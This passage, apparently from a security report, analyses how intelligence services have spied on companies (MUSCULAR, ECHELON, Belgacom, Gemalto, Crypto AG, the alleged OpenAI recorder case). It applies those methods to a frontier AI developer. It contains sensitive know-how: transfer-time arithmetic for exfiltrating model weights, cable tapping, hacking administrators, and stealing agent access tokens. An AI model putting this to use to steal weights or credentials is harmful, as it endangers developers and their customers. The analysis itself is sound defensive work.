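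The New York Times also reported, in October 1995, that intelligence officers had briefed the American negotiator, Mickey Kantor, on what Japanese officials and car executives were saying among themselves during that spring's US-Japan talks on car trade. The information reportedly came from the CIA's Tokyo station and NSA eavesdropping. This report also relies on unnamed officials, and no court or official inquiry has published evidence to confirm it.

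Both operations targeted negotiating positions rather than technology, which is consistent with the official American position that the government does not steal for companies. But this would have given Japanese carmakers little comfort, since American carmakers stood to gain if the United States got a better deal.

### What exposure cost

Allies caught spying on companies faced few consequences. Clarke found it hard to name a case in which economic espionage had truly disrupted relations with the United States. An American intelligence official said in 1996, "The trend with Israel is to catch them, then back off politically." NAPCO, a Connecticut company, paid a $750,000 fine after admitting that it had illegally exported to Israel a process for plating tank barrels, but the United States prosecuted no Israelis. In a case about cluster bombs, the State Department persuaded the Justice Department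 not to prosecute.

Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act that October. The act made stealing a trade secret to benefit any foreign government, allied or not, a federal crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Before then, federal prosecutors had to prosecute such thefts under laws against wire fraud or moving stolen property, and Goldberg's case went to a county court. Clarke objected that the act punishes individuals but not the state that sent them.

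The first charges under the act's foreign-government section, in 2001, concerned an ally. Prosecutors accused Takashi Okamoto, a Japanese scientist, of taking genetic material for Alzheimer's research from the Cleveland Clinic to benefit Riken, a research institute funded by the Japanese government. A co-defendant, Hiroaki Serizawa, pleaded guilty only to making false statements. Okamoto had returned to Japan, and in 2004 a Tokyo court refused to extradite him.

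These outcomes suggest that the earlier invented figure of 150 units for damage to intelligence sharing and trade may be far too high. If the damage is closer to 15 units, and losing access is still a loss of 50, the expected loss at a one-in-five chance of exposure falls from 40 units to 13. A paying customer that would gain 10 units from spying should still hold off, but by a margin of only 3 units, and only if it believes that Washington would actually cut off its access. It may doubt that, because Israel kept its F-16s.

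However, Recon/Optical may be the wrong comparison for an AI developer. A former defence intelligence official told Clarke that spying affects cooperation more the closer it comes to national defence, which is why Pollard did so much more harm than the theft of camera designs. American officials now describe AI in terms they once reserved for military secrets. In the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the FBI's director calls protecting the technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. An ally caught spying on a frontier developer today might well face a response closer to the one in the Pollard case.

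### The same methods at an AI developer

Much of what an intelligence service would want from a developer is small. At about 2,000 characters a page, the text of Recon/Optical's 50,000 pages comes to roughly 100 megabytes. The one-gigabyte daily cap would hold back model weights for years, but it would let out ten times that much text on the first day.

Employees can pass on some of the most valuable knowledge without taking a file. An engineer who remembers which mix of training data failed, and what fixed it, can explain this over dinner, and no download log will show it. Stealing from memory is limited because most people know only their own part of a project, details fade, and methods go out of date. An easier way for a government to get the same knowledge is to offer the engineer a job. California law voids most noncompete agreements, and although trade-secret law still applies after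 someone leaves, it is hard to prove what a person said in a meeting abroad.

Developers recruit from all over the world, so many intelligence services can find employees who share a language or home town with their officers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that only 37% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States. Treating the rest as suspects would be a mistake. Citing a 1997 FBI affidavit, Clarke writes that David Tenenbaum, a Jewish civilian engineer with the US Army, admitted giving classified information to Israeli liaison officers. Tenenbaum denied being a spy, and prosecutors never charged him. In 2008 the Pentagon's inspector general found that investigators had subjected him to unusual scrutiny because of his religion and ethnic background. Intelligence services can use nationality and ethnicity to decide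 whom to approach, but employers need better evidence to vet staff, because these traits reveal almost nothing about whether a particular engineer has agreed to help.

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, shows how someone might physically steal secrets from a developer, whoever was behind it. On 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a conference room television. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Company leaders used the room to discuss unpublished research and product plans, and sometimes to meet government officials. Prosecutors say Alfozan, who had joined the company in July 2025, had no right to use the room.

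The conference room had no camera at the time. Footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room half a dozen times in September, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and within days it filmed Alfozan coming in and checking behind the television. According to the complaint, he had also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and had left a bag containing his wallet and a second recorder in another room. The Jerusalem Post also reports an allegation that he used his wife's chatbot account to work out how to build a recorder with encrypted storage and live listening.

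If all this is right, the operation was technically clever but careless in other ways. It also avoided most of the controls that protect model weights, because a microphone in a meeting room isn't connected to the company's network. OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights or source code. Prosecutors later alleged that he had also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026).

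Besides the plane tickets and the bail offer, prosecutors cite Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who they say repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in the kingdom. He replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Prosecutors also say that a Saudi military official paid for the flight his wife and son took out of the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers say the family had bought tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. They add that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the following month (ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026)).

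A job offer is legal, and when prosecutors described this one in October, they had not said what the recordings were for. Later that month, investigators were considering an economic espionage charge over a possible plan to share information with Saudi officials, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026). The article did not report a completed transfer. In November, the defence told the court that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was continuing. By early December, they had added no charge, and no public evidence showed that any government had received the recordings.

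## Intercepting a company's communications and internal traffic

An intelligence service can copy a company's traffic from a cable without recruiting an employee or hiding a recorder inside the company. *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception* (Schmid, 2001), written for the European Parliament, notes that interception leaves no trace and no evidence that a company could take to court. But the service gets only what the company happens to send.

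### How bulk interception works

Bulk interception means copying everything that passes some point on a network and searching the copy afterwards. This is fairly easy with satellites, because the signal comes down over a wide area and anyone there with a suitable dish can receive it. Most traffic now travels by fibre-optic cable. To intercept it, an attacker can fit a splitter that diverts a little of the light into a second fibre, which usually requires help from whoever runs the cable or the building where it ends.

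The copy is too big to keep for long, so computers search it for selectors, the terms that mark an item as wanted. Most selectors are identifiers for a person or device, such as an email address, phone number or SIM card number. Services rarely use keywords, because a word like "bomb" would match far too much traffic, according to *New details about the selectors NSA provided to BND* (2015). A single email address may need up to 20 selectors, because software writes the same address in different ways, such as replacing the @ sign with "%40".

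Encryption scrambles the content of messages, so a selector for an email address no longer finds the address inside them. The interceptor can still see which computers are communicating, when, and how much they send. To read the content, it needs the keys, a weakness in the encryption, or a place where the traffic travels unencrypted.

### MUSCULAR

On 30 October 2013, the Washington Post story *NSA Infiltrates Links to Yahoo, Google Data Centers Worldwide, Snowden Documents Say* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013) reported that the NSA and its British partner GCHQ were copying entire flows of data from the fibre cables that Google and Yahoo each used to link their own data centres. The programme was called MUSCULAR. The story relied on documents from Edward Snowden and on interviews with officials.

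Google and Yahoo kept users' data in several data centres to prevent losses and delays, and sent large amounts between the centres to keep the copies up to date. Yahoo sometimes sent years of a user's email at once. The companies had reportedly bought or leased thousands of miles of cable for their exclusive use, and insiders told the reporters they had had reason to think these private networks were safe. Google therefore encrypted traffic between its users and the edge of its network, where it removed the encryption and sent the data on in readable form. A sketch on an NSA slide marks that spot with the words "added and removed here!" and a smiley face.

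GCHQ stored everything it copied in a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. NSA software then unpacked the companies' data formats and applied filters, some of which discarded unwanted material such as traffic from Google's web crawler, which indexes web pages. Those formats are the best evidence that the agencies tapped internal links. According to The Verge's *New evidence surfaces that NSA and GCHQ tapped into Google and Yahoo* (2013), the NSA had data in a format that Google used only on its own network, and instructions for unpacking a private Yahoo format. The Post established that the agencies intercepted the data on British territory, but not how they did it.

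An NSA document dated 9 January 2013 lists 181,280,466 new records for the preceding 30 days, or about six million a day, according to the longer version of the story in the Sun Journal. A record could be the text of an email or only a note of who wrote to whom and when, so the total doesn't show how many people it covers. The British allowed the NSA 100,000 selectors, or about 60 records a day for each selector. The reporters thought selectors could not easily account for so many records. Part of the explanation may be that data centres send each other the same mailbox repeatedly, but outsiders can't check this.

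The NSA could already compel both companies to hand over data through PRISM, which the surveillance court supervised. But collecting the data abroad fell under Executive Order 12333, which has looser rules than the surveillance statute. The court has no jurisdiction over such operations, Congress conducts little oversight of them, and the NSA may presume that anyone using a foreign data link is a foreigner. In 2011 the court had ruled that a much smaller programme using similar methods on American cables was illegal. John Schindler, a former NSA analyst who often defends the agency, told the Post that NSA lawyers look for ways to "maximize collection by exploiting every loophole".

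For Google and Yahoo, GCHQ was an allied government's service and the NSA was their own government's. The two agencies used the same tap, so a company that guarded only against foreign governments would have misjudged this operation. The agencies were apparently targeting the companies' users, though. According to the briefing documents, MUSCULAR produced leads against hostile foreign governments, and nothing in the reporting suggests that either agency wanted Google's or Yahoo's trade secrets.

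Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, was asked about the story before he had read it and said the agency did "not have access to Google servers, Yahoo servers". Reason points out that the story was about the circuits between data centres, not the servers. The NSA later said in a statement that it pursued only valid foreign intelligence targets and followed procedures approved by the Attorney General to protect Americans' privacy. The agency did not deny tapping the circuits in either reply.

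Google announced in September 2013, before the Post approached it about the tap, that it was rushing to encrypt traffic between its data centres. By March 2014 it said it was encrypting every Gmail message that moved between them. Yahoo had announced no such plan when the story appeared, but it promised in November to encrypt its own traffic between data centres and had done so by the end of March 2014. A tap on the same cables would then have collected scrambled data.

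### ECHELON and European contracts

In other cases, an agency may have wanted a company's own secrets. ECHELON was the reported code name of a system that the Five Eyes countries used to intercept communications, especially those sent by satellite. The European Parliament set up a committee on it in July 2000, amid claims that the United States was using it against European companies. The committee had no formal proof that the system existed. It nevertheless concluded from many consistent statements, some of them American, that the system's existence was "no longer in doubt", according to the European Parliament's *Echelon interception system* (2001). But Agence Europe's *No proof of economic espionage* (2001) reported that the committee found no concrete proof that anyone had used ECHELON for economic espionage.

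The specific accusations came from the press. One accusation in Schmid's table is that the NSA intercepted faxes and phone calls between Airbus and the Saudis over a $6 billion sale of airliners to Saudi Arabia's national airline in 1994. According to a German business magazine, the NSA passed what it learned to Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, while according to the version based on American newspapers, it uncovered bribes by Airbus. An American company won the contract in both versions. Accounts of a $1.4 billion Brazilian radar contract, which the French company Thomson lost to the American company Raytheon, differ in much the same way.

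American officials defended the interception and denied the favouritism. James Woolsey, the former CIA director, repeated the argument about European bribery to committee members without giving specific examples. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress in April 2000 that spying to give American companies an unfair advantage was neither policy nor practice. He also said that the CIA passed evidence of bribery to other agencies, which looked for ways to help the American company. An American company could therefore win a contract because of an intercept it never saw. Tenet admitted that no law banned collecting competitive intelligence.

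Schmid doubted that interception was a good way to steal from companies. The report argues that interception produces useful industrial secrets "only by chance", because companies keep most of them on their own premises. The report makes exceptions for companies that pass interim results from Europe to America and on to Asia as the working day moves, for videoconferences, and for negotiators abroad who consult head office.

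### Petrobras

On 8 September 2013, Brazilian television showed NSA slides that named Petrobras, the state-run oil company. CounterVortex's *Brazil* dates the slides to May 2012. Brazil and the United States are both parties to a 1947 mutual defence treaty, but their intelligence services are not close partners, so Petrobras was a target in a friendly country only in a loose sense.

According to *US spied on Brazil's Petrobras, Google* (2013), the slides came from a training manual on how to target the private networks of big companies. Besides Petrobras, they named Google and SWIFT, which handles international bank transfers. The TV programme didn't say what the NSA had obtained from any of the three, but DW's *NSA reportedly spied on oil giant* (2013) describes it as reporting that the NSA had accessed all three networks. The NSA may well have done so, since an instructor would probably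 choose real examples, but a company's name in a training manual doesn't prove that anyone took its data.

The motive was also an inference. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, said that if the documents were confirmed, the reasons for the spying must have been "economic and strategic" rather than national security, according to The Register's *Brazilian TV show accuses NSA of spying on oil firm* (2013). Brazil was about to auction the huge Libra offshore oil field, and some Brazilians suspected that the spying was meant to help American bidders. No American oil company bid that October. This counts somewhat against the suspicion, although a company might have stayed away because of what it had learned from the spying.

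The NSA had told The Washington Post in August that the Defense Department broke into computer networks but did not engage in economic espionage. After the broadcast, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said it was "not a secret" that American agencies collected economic and financial information, for example to get early warning of a financial crisis (The Guardian, *NSA accused of spying on Brazilian oil company Petrobras*, 2013). FedScoop quotes him denying that the agencies stole trade secrets for American companies or gave those companies intelligence to make them more competitive. These statements did not rule out reading Petrobras's traffic for the government's own use.

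### The German selectors

The evidence is better for EADS, the European aerospace group now called Airbus, and its helicopter subsidiary Eurocopter. In 2004 the United States handed its satellite listening station at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, to the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. In return, the BND searched the intercepted traffic for the NSA's selectors, or search terms, and shared the results. The BND downloaded selectors from a server several times a day, according to Help Net Security's *German intelligence agency helped NSA spy on EU companies*. By 2013 the NSA had reportedly supplied about 690,000 telephone selectors and 7.8 million internet selectors.

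German law forbids the BND from collecting Germans' communications for the NSA, so BND staff tried to remove German selectors, first by hand and from 2008 with an automated filter. The filter caught obvious ones, such as email addresses ending in ".de", but missed most Germans who used a foreign email service. The BND made hardly any effort to protect other Europeans.

In April 2015 the press reported that the selectors had covered European companies. The government refused to show the lists to the parliamentary inquiry, but let Kurt Graulich, a former federal judge, read them. His report to the Bundestag, the German parliament, confirms that in late 2005 BND staff noticed 73 phone numbers among the NSA's selectors, all outside Germany, that belonged to EADS and Eurocopter. The BND removed them in January 2006. Until then, it had been searching for the companies' numbers on the NSA's behalf.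 About half of the numbers reappear in a later list of rejected selectors, and the BND thinks the NSA probably sent them again.

The numbers show that the NSA wanted these companies' calls, but not why. Many people inferred economic espionage, and Airbus said it would file a criminal complaint. Both companies made military aircraft, and Bad Aibling concentrated on satellite links from places such as the Middle East, Afghanistan and Africa, which fits an interest in arms sales better than an interest in designs. Economic espionage is still possible, because until 2008 the partnership also tapped cables in Frankfurt, and a call about an arms sale could include a bid price.

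Graulich also examined 39,082 selectors that the BND had rejected by March 2015. Most of the people and offices behind them belonged to European governments, and Graulich judged that targeting these governments so broadly was a serious breach of the agreement between the BND and the NSA. The rejected selectors were only about half a percent of those the NSA had supplied, and Graulich warned against treating them as typical. The number of companies targeted could be higher than the list shows, because a selector that the BND never questioned would not appear on it.

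The German government promised stricter guidelines and closer supervision. The NSA does not seem to have publicly explained the EADS and Eurocopter numbers. Two opposition parties asked Germany's constitutional court to give the inquiry access to the lists, but the court sided with the government (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016).

*New details about the selectors* cites press reports from November 2015 that parliamentary investigators had found the FBI and American companies, including the defence manufacturer Lockheed, among the BND's own selectors. If the reports are correct, an allied service was looking for an American technology company's communications, which is closer to an American AI developer's situation than anything in the ECHELON table.

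### An AI developer's traffic

A frontier developer sends a great deal of data between buildings. Its training sites exchange data and saved copies of unfinished models. It copies finished models to the data centres, many of them owned by cloud partners, that serve customers. Researchers in San Francisco and London pass work across time zones and discuss it on video, much as in Schmid's exceptions. Customers' questions and the model's answers cross the public internet all day.

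A two-terabyte set of weights is 16,000 gigabits, so sending it takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, a common speed for links between data centres. It takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and nearly four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. An attacker tapping the link gets a copy in the same time. A one-gigabyte daily cap on outgoing data wouldn't prevent this, because the developer is moving the file for its own purposes.

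Intelligence services could handle that much data. If the average MUSCULAR record was 10 kilobytes (an invented figure), the 30 days of records came to about 1.8 terabytes, slightly less than one such model. Storing everything on a full 100-gigabit link for three days, as GCHQ's buffer might, would take about 3,200 terabytes, which is expensive but well within a national agency's means.

Catching the whole model in readable form is harder. A developer moves its weights only occasionally, may split them across several cables, and can send them by a route the service hasn't tapped. If the tap misses part of the transfer, the service can't ask for it again. The weights also contain no email address or phone number, so ordinary selectors wouldn't find them, and a filter designed to save storage might discard them as it discarded traffic from Google's web crawler. A service could instead look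 for very large transfers between known training sites, but it would have to set up that search in advance.

Conversations are easier to collect than model weights because each is small and useful on its own. At 10 kilobytes each, 200 million conversations take up as much space as the weights. A tap that sees 1% of a developer's traffic could get about 1% of the conversations, while 1% of the weights would be almost worthless. Account names and email addresses are also good selectors for picking out particular users' conversations. Credentials, such as passwords and the access keys that programs use to log in, are smaller still, often under a hundred characters. One key could let an intelligence service into an account or server until someone changes the key, so even a tap that never caught the weights might help someone steal them.

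The law may encourage a friendly service to intercept a developer's traffic abroad. OpenAI and its partners announced a data centre in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and traffic between there and the United States would cross cables that the NSA could tap under the looser rules for collection abroad. But the NSA generally needs a court order to target an American person or company deliberately, even abroad, so the looser rules would probably help it collect foreign users' data more than the developer's own secrets. The court-order requirement doesn't bind GCHQ, though the Five Eyes custom against targeting one another's citizens may restrain it.

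Encryption would now prevent most of this reading. Developers encrypt their connections with customers, and large cloud companies commonly encrypt links between their data centres. The weak points are the places where someone removes the encryption, as in the NSA's sketch. A customer's question may pass through a company that blocks cyberattacks and then through a cloud partner's servers, and either may need to decrypt it. If one of them sends it on unencrypted, someone tapping the connection beyond that point can read it, even if the developer protects its own links well.

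An eavesdropper can sometimes infer the topic of a properly encrypted chatbot conversation without decrypting it. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, which uses only the size and timing of the encrypted packets that carry a chatbot's answer. They trained software to recognise conversations about money laundering, and it did so with high accuracy for many of the models they tested. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random amounts of text to the packets to disguise their size.

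## Hacking engineers to reach a company's keys and customers

In 2009, GCHQ began developing ways around what its documents called the "encryption problem". It would break into telecoms companies and take traffic before they encrypted it, according to a reconstruction by The Intercept (2015) from Edward Snowden's leaked files. Two of its targets were Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company, and Gemalto, a Dutch-based maker of SIM cards, neither of which had been accused of doing anything wrong.

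### How GCHQ got into Belgacom

Belgacom, now called Proximus, belonged mostly to the Belgian state. Its subsidiary BICS ran one of the world's largest roaming hubs, which connect travellers' phones to their home networks. According to the documents, GCHQ wanted to spy on the phones of targets travelling in Europe, and then to get into the links between Belgacom and its partners abroad. NATO and the main EU institutions were Belgacom customers, and The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) suggests that GCHQ may also have wanted their communications, which is plausible but inferred from the customer list.

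GCHQ kept databases on engineers and system administrators at network operators around the world, because these employees have access to other people's data. To find targets at Belgacom, its analysts first searched traffic they had already intercepted for internet addresses that seemed to belong to the company's maintenance and security staff. They then confirmed each person's identity with cookies, the small files that Google, Yahoo and LinkedIn leave on a computer to recognise it later. The documents name three engineers.

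GCHQ watched the three men's browsing, then redirected them to a fake LinkedIn page that infected their computers. SiliconANGLE's *How GCHQ faked LinkedIn and Slashdot to hack Belgacom, OPEC & others* (2013), which follows a Der Spiegel story, reports that GCHQ also imitated Slashdot, a technology news site. An employee whom a spy tries to recruit can refuse or tell the company, but these engineers had no such chance because they had only visited a website they already used.

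Through the infected computers, GCHQ could use the engineers' access to reach the rest of the network. A GCHQ review of January to March 2011 recorded access "both deep into the network and at the edge of the network". By December, GCHQ had broken into links that carried mobile browsing and multimedia messages between Belgacom and other operators. It also obtained data that the operators sent each other through encrypted tunnels.

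### Discovery and clean-up

Belgacom found the intrusion because of a fault in its email. In the summer of 2012, BICS staff complained that messages weren't arriving, and technicians couldn't work out why. The problem came back worse in June 2013, after a Windows update. Belgacom asked Microsoft for help and then hired Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, which found malware disguised as Microsoft software. People who worked on the investigation told The Intercept that without the email fault, the malware would probably have stayed for several more years. Some security firms already knew of the malware but had said nothing publicly.

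Investigators found the malware on more than 120 systems, including up to 70 personal computers. It was also on the Cisco routers at the core of Belgacom's international network. GCHQ may have hacked the routers remotely, or someone may have altered them before delivery. The investigators could not find out which, because Belgacom let only Cisco employees handle the routers. Soon afterwards, Belgacom told Fox-IT to stop investigating and write up its findings, under a confidentiality agreement.

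On 30 August the intruders remotely deleted parts of the malware, and in mid-September Belgacom began a full purge. On 16 September it announced that there was "no indication of any impact on the customers or their data". Four days later, Der Spiegel published documents that identified GCHQ as the attacker. According to Statewatch's *Belgacom Attack*, one of them gave the aim as "to enable better exploitation of Belgacom".

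Belgacom's reassurance is hard to reconcile with GCHQ's account of intercepting traffic between operators. But nobody outside the agencies knows how much customer data they took, because the malware encrypted the files it collected and investigators could not fully decrypt them. It is also unclear whether the purge removed the malware. Belgacom's managers told a European Parliament committee that the purge had been "meticulous", but an anonymous source familiar with the investigation believed the malware was still there.

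The company replaced thousands of computers and promised more than $55 million for security reforms. It hired people to try to break into its own network, monitored internal activity constantly, and cut the number of computers that could reach sensitive systems. The Belgian IT news site Computable, citing the newspaper De Tijd, puts the total cost of the hack at about €50 million. The Brussels Times' *New evidence that hacking of Proximus was work of British intelligence* describes the €50 million as spending on better security, so it probably covers much of the same spending as the $55 million.

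### The Belgian inquiry

Belgacom filed a criminal complaint in July 2013. Investigators traced the stolen data to rented servers in India, the Netherlands, Indonesia and Romania. The rental companies handed over their customers' names and addresses, which led to Germany and Denmark, but the people did not exist and one address was a theatre. Some of the rental payments came from prepaid cards bought anonymously in Britain. The malware's code also contained "Daredevil" and "Warriorpride", names that appear in Snowden's documents for a hacking tool used by GCHQ and the NSA. The police still considered all this circumstantial evidence.

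They also got little help from other governments. In late 2013 they approached Europol, the EU's police agency, which replied that it would not investigate a member state, according to The Intercept's sources. Prosecutors decided not to ask Snowden to testify because it might upset the United States, whose help Belgium needed in tracking terrorists. When the European Parliament invited GCHQ's director to a hearing, Britain declined on the grounds that intelligence was the sole responsibility of each member state, in a letter quoted in Statewatch's *Belgacom downplays UK hacking allegations at EU hearing*.

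Britain also refused to say who owned three internet addresses that the intruders had used to control the malware. It told the Belgians that answering could endanger its sovereignty, security and public order, according to Computable's summary of a leaked prosecutors' report. Hope writes in *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* that prosecutors accused GCHQ of trying to sabotage the inquiry, but this refusal is the only obstruction the article describes.

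The prosecutors concluded in 2018 that GCHQ was at least involved, but that they could not prove a case against any named person. They planned to close the file without charges. Britain has never publicly acknowledged a role.

In January 2016 the Belgian telecoms minister, Alexander De Croo, publicly wondered whether Belgium's own intelligence services had secretly agreed to the operation, though he admitted that he did not have access to everything. The Belgian Standing Intelligence Agencies Review Committee, which did have access to classified files, had already found that neither of the country's two services took part in the hack, according to its *Activity Report 2014. Activity Report 2015* (2017). The committee added that Belgian law would not have let the services take an operator's data without the operator's knowledge. It criticised the civilian service for paying almost no attention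 to mass interception by the United States and Britain, which the service regarded as friendly countries and useful sources of intelligence.

### Gemalto's keys

Gemalto made about two billion SIM cards a year for some 450 mobile operators. It burned a secret key into each card and gave the operator a copy. The phone and the network use this key to authenticate each other and encrypt their connection. An eavesdropper who also has the key can record calls over the air and decrypt them without touching the operator's systems, which leaves no trace for the operator to find. Because the key never changes, eavesdroppers can also decrypt calls they recorded before they got it.

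SIM makers had to send operators these keys in large batches. The Intercept (2015) reported on 19 February 2015, again from Snowden's documents, that GCHQ and the NSA had been stealing the keys. GCHQ staff noted in an April 2010 document that many makers sent the key files by email or file transfer with weak encryption, and occasionally with none.

GCHQ found these deliveries by reading employees' email. In a trial from January to March 2010, it searched messages for technical terms used to assign keys to phones. It scored more than 150 email addresses by how often those terms came up, then concentrated on the high scorers. They worked for phone makers, mobile operators and SIM suppliers. Belgacom was among the operators whose employees' emails GCHQ collected.

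In one two-week period, GCHQ read the email of 130 people and got nearly 8,000 keys, or about 60 per person. In another, it got 85,000 keys from just six addresses, or about 14,000 per address. Knowing which few employees handled the deliveries evidently yielded far more keys than reading a lot of mail. One Gemalto employee in Thailand attracted the analysts' interest because he sent encrypted files. They did not claim to have read the files, but noted that he would be a good starting point for expanding the operation.

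GCHQ also attacked Gemalto's own computers. According to a slide, it planted malware on several of them, and the slide's author wrote, "we believe we have their entire network". In 2011 GCHQ searched the email of employees in France and Poland for a way into the company's main data stores and the factories that put keys on cards. It was also preparing similar thefts from a German competitor, Giesecke & Devrient. These preparations support security researcher Schneier's view, in *NSA/GCHQ Hacks SIM Card Database and Steals Billions of Keys* (2015), that the agencies were very unlikely to have attacked only one such company.

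### What Gemalto found

Gemalto learned of the operation from journalists, about five years after it began. At first its security team found no trace of a break-in. Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) published findings that confirmed part of it. The company had noticed two sophisticated attacks in 2010. In June someone tried to spy on the office network at a French site, and in July someone sent a customer fake Gemalto emails with a malicious attachment. Gemalto dealt with both at the time without knowing who was behind them. It now thought an operation by the NSA and GCHQ had "probably happened".

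However, Gemalto denied that the agencies could have stolen keys on a massive scale. It said the intruders had reached only its office networks, which did not hold SIM keys, and that by 2010 it was already sending nearly all its keys through a secure system. GCHQ's own documents give this some support. Its automated searches got no keys from Pakistani networks, and Gemalto says it used the secure system for its Pakistani customers.

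Gemalto also found mistakes in the leaked material. One list placed Gemalto factories in Japan, Colombia and Italy, where the company said it had none of that kind. It also said it had never sold cards to four of the twelve operators in the documents, including the Somali one from which GCHQ had reportedly taken 300,000 keys. The individual batches The Intercept describes total fewer than 400,000 keys, so at least three quarters of those were not Gemalto's, though The Intercept puts the number taken over three months in the millions. Gemalto said that only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one GCHQ table came from SIM suppliers.

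Gemalto also made the doubtful claim that stolen keys would help a spy only against old 2G phones, and that 3G and 4G were not vulnerable. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had told The Intercept that spies need the keys mainly for newer networks, because 2G encryption is so weak that there are other ways around it. Green's account fits the design of 3G and 4G better, since the phone and the network still compute each connection's encryption key from the permanent key on the SIM card. However, an operator's own secret settings can make a stolen key useless by itself.

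The evidence shows fairly clearly that GCHQ intercepted keys on their way to many operators, and GCHQ probably also got into some of Gemalto's computers. The evidence doesn't show that GCHQ took all the keys in Gemalto's store, since a slide's boast beginning "we believe" is weak evidence. But Gemalto had less than a week to investigate events from 2010 and 2011, and it had customers to reassure. Belgacom had also said that its customers were unaffected.

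The Dutch government said little. The interior minister, Ronald Plasterk, saw no reason to advise people to replace their SIM cards, according to AIVD's letter to parliament, *Simkaarten Gemalto* (2015). While an inquiry was under way, he declined in written answers to the lower house to say whether GCHQ or the NSA had been active in the Netherlands. No prosecution appears to have followed.

### An AI developer's suppliers

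GCHQ chose its targets at both companies for the access their jobs gave them. A frontier developer has administrators with similar access, and it also depends on administrators at other companies, whom it doesn't hire or vet. For example, developers run many of their models on servers rented from cloud providers. Depending on how a provider has set up its systems, some of its staff may be able to reach the servers' memory, which holds the model weights while the model runs, or the keys that decrypt stored copies.

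Identity suppliers check employees' passwords and log-in codes, so an intruder who controlled a supplier's systems might be able to log in as one of the developer's engineers. Gemalto itself made log-in devices for businesses, though it said the attacks had not affected its other products. In 2011, hackers broke into RSA, an American maker of log-in tokens, and attackers then used the stolen information against the defence company Lockheed Martin. American officials blamed China, but a friendly intelligence service could use the same method.

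Chip suppliers resemble Gemalto most closely. Nvidia gives each of its recent data-centre chips a secret key, which the chip uses to prove that it is genuine and running in a protected mode. But a SIM card works only if the operator has a copy of its key, whereas a customer can check an Nvidia chip using public information. Nvidia therefore doesn't have to send anyone the secret keys, so a spy couldn't find them by searching its employees' email. The spy would have to get into the systems that create the keys, or steal the keys that Nvidia uses to approve its chips and software. Those are much harder targets, but a theft would affect every developer that relies on the chips.

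The number of suppliers matters as well as their quality. If ten suppliers had this kind of access, and each had a 5% chance of a successful break-in in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one break-in that year would be about 40%. An intelligence service can also study all ten, as GCHQ studied Belgacom's engineers, and try the weakest first.

How long an intruder goes unnoticed also affects what it can steal. The intruders at Belgacom went unnoticed for about two and a half years, and they took data out during business hours so that it would blend in with ordinary traffic. Over the same period, an intruder could remove two terabytes of model weights by taking about 2.2 gigabytes a day, though the model would be out of date by the end.

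### The developer as a route to its customers

A spy trying to reach a foreign ministry through its AI supplier would target the engineers who run the servers that handle conversations and the staff who can read stored conversations to investigate misuse. A single break-in could expose many customers, as it did at Belgacom.

AI agents give attackers another way to reach a developer's customers. An agent that answers email or writes code needs permission to use the customer's accounts, and the developer often stores the access tokens that grant it. Like a SIM key, such a token is a secret held by a supplier that gives access to someone else's communications. Someone who stole one could read a customer's mailbox directly, and this might look like the agent's normal work. Unlike the owner of a SIM card, the customer can cancel a token and issue a new one in minutes, but only if someone notices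 the theft.

The American and G20 rules on trade secrets do not protect a company from this kind of hacking, because an intelligence service that did it would be seeking the customers' communications, as GCHQ was when it hacked Belgacom and Gemalto.

The Five Eyes custom may protect some developers better than others. It doesn't cover Mistral, just as it didn't cover Belgacom or Gemalto. But if GCHQ broke into OpenAI or Anthropic, it would risk a quarrel with its most important partner. If it wanted a foreign official's conversations with either company's models, it would probably do better to ask the NSA, which could compel the developer to hand them over.

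## Weakened encryption products and intercepted equipment

Breaking into a supplier, as GCHQ did with Gemalto, may fail. A government with enough influence over a supplier can instead get it to sell a product with weak encryption, which the target then buys and uses to protect its secrets. The intelligence service still has to intercept the target's encrypted messages, but it can read them, and nothing on the target's own network looks wrong.

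Few governments can do this, because it requires companies that other countries buy from, or influence over the technical standards those companies follow. The United States has plenty of both.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's BND had secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. The CIA bought out the Germans in the early 1990s and kept the company until 2018. The reporters relied on an internal CIA history and recollections the BND had gathered from its staff. Both agencies declined to comment, but officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine.

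The machines combined each message with a long stream of characters that was supposed to look random. In the weakened models, the stream repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern, which sometimes cut months of code-breaking to seconds. Only a few trusted governments got secure models. The targets included Italy, Greece, Turkey and Spain, which belonged to NATO for some or all of that time. The Germans were apparently surprised that the Americans would spy on all but their closest allies.

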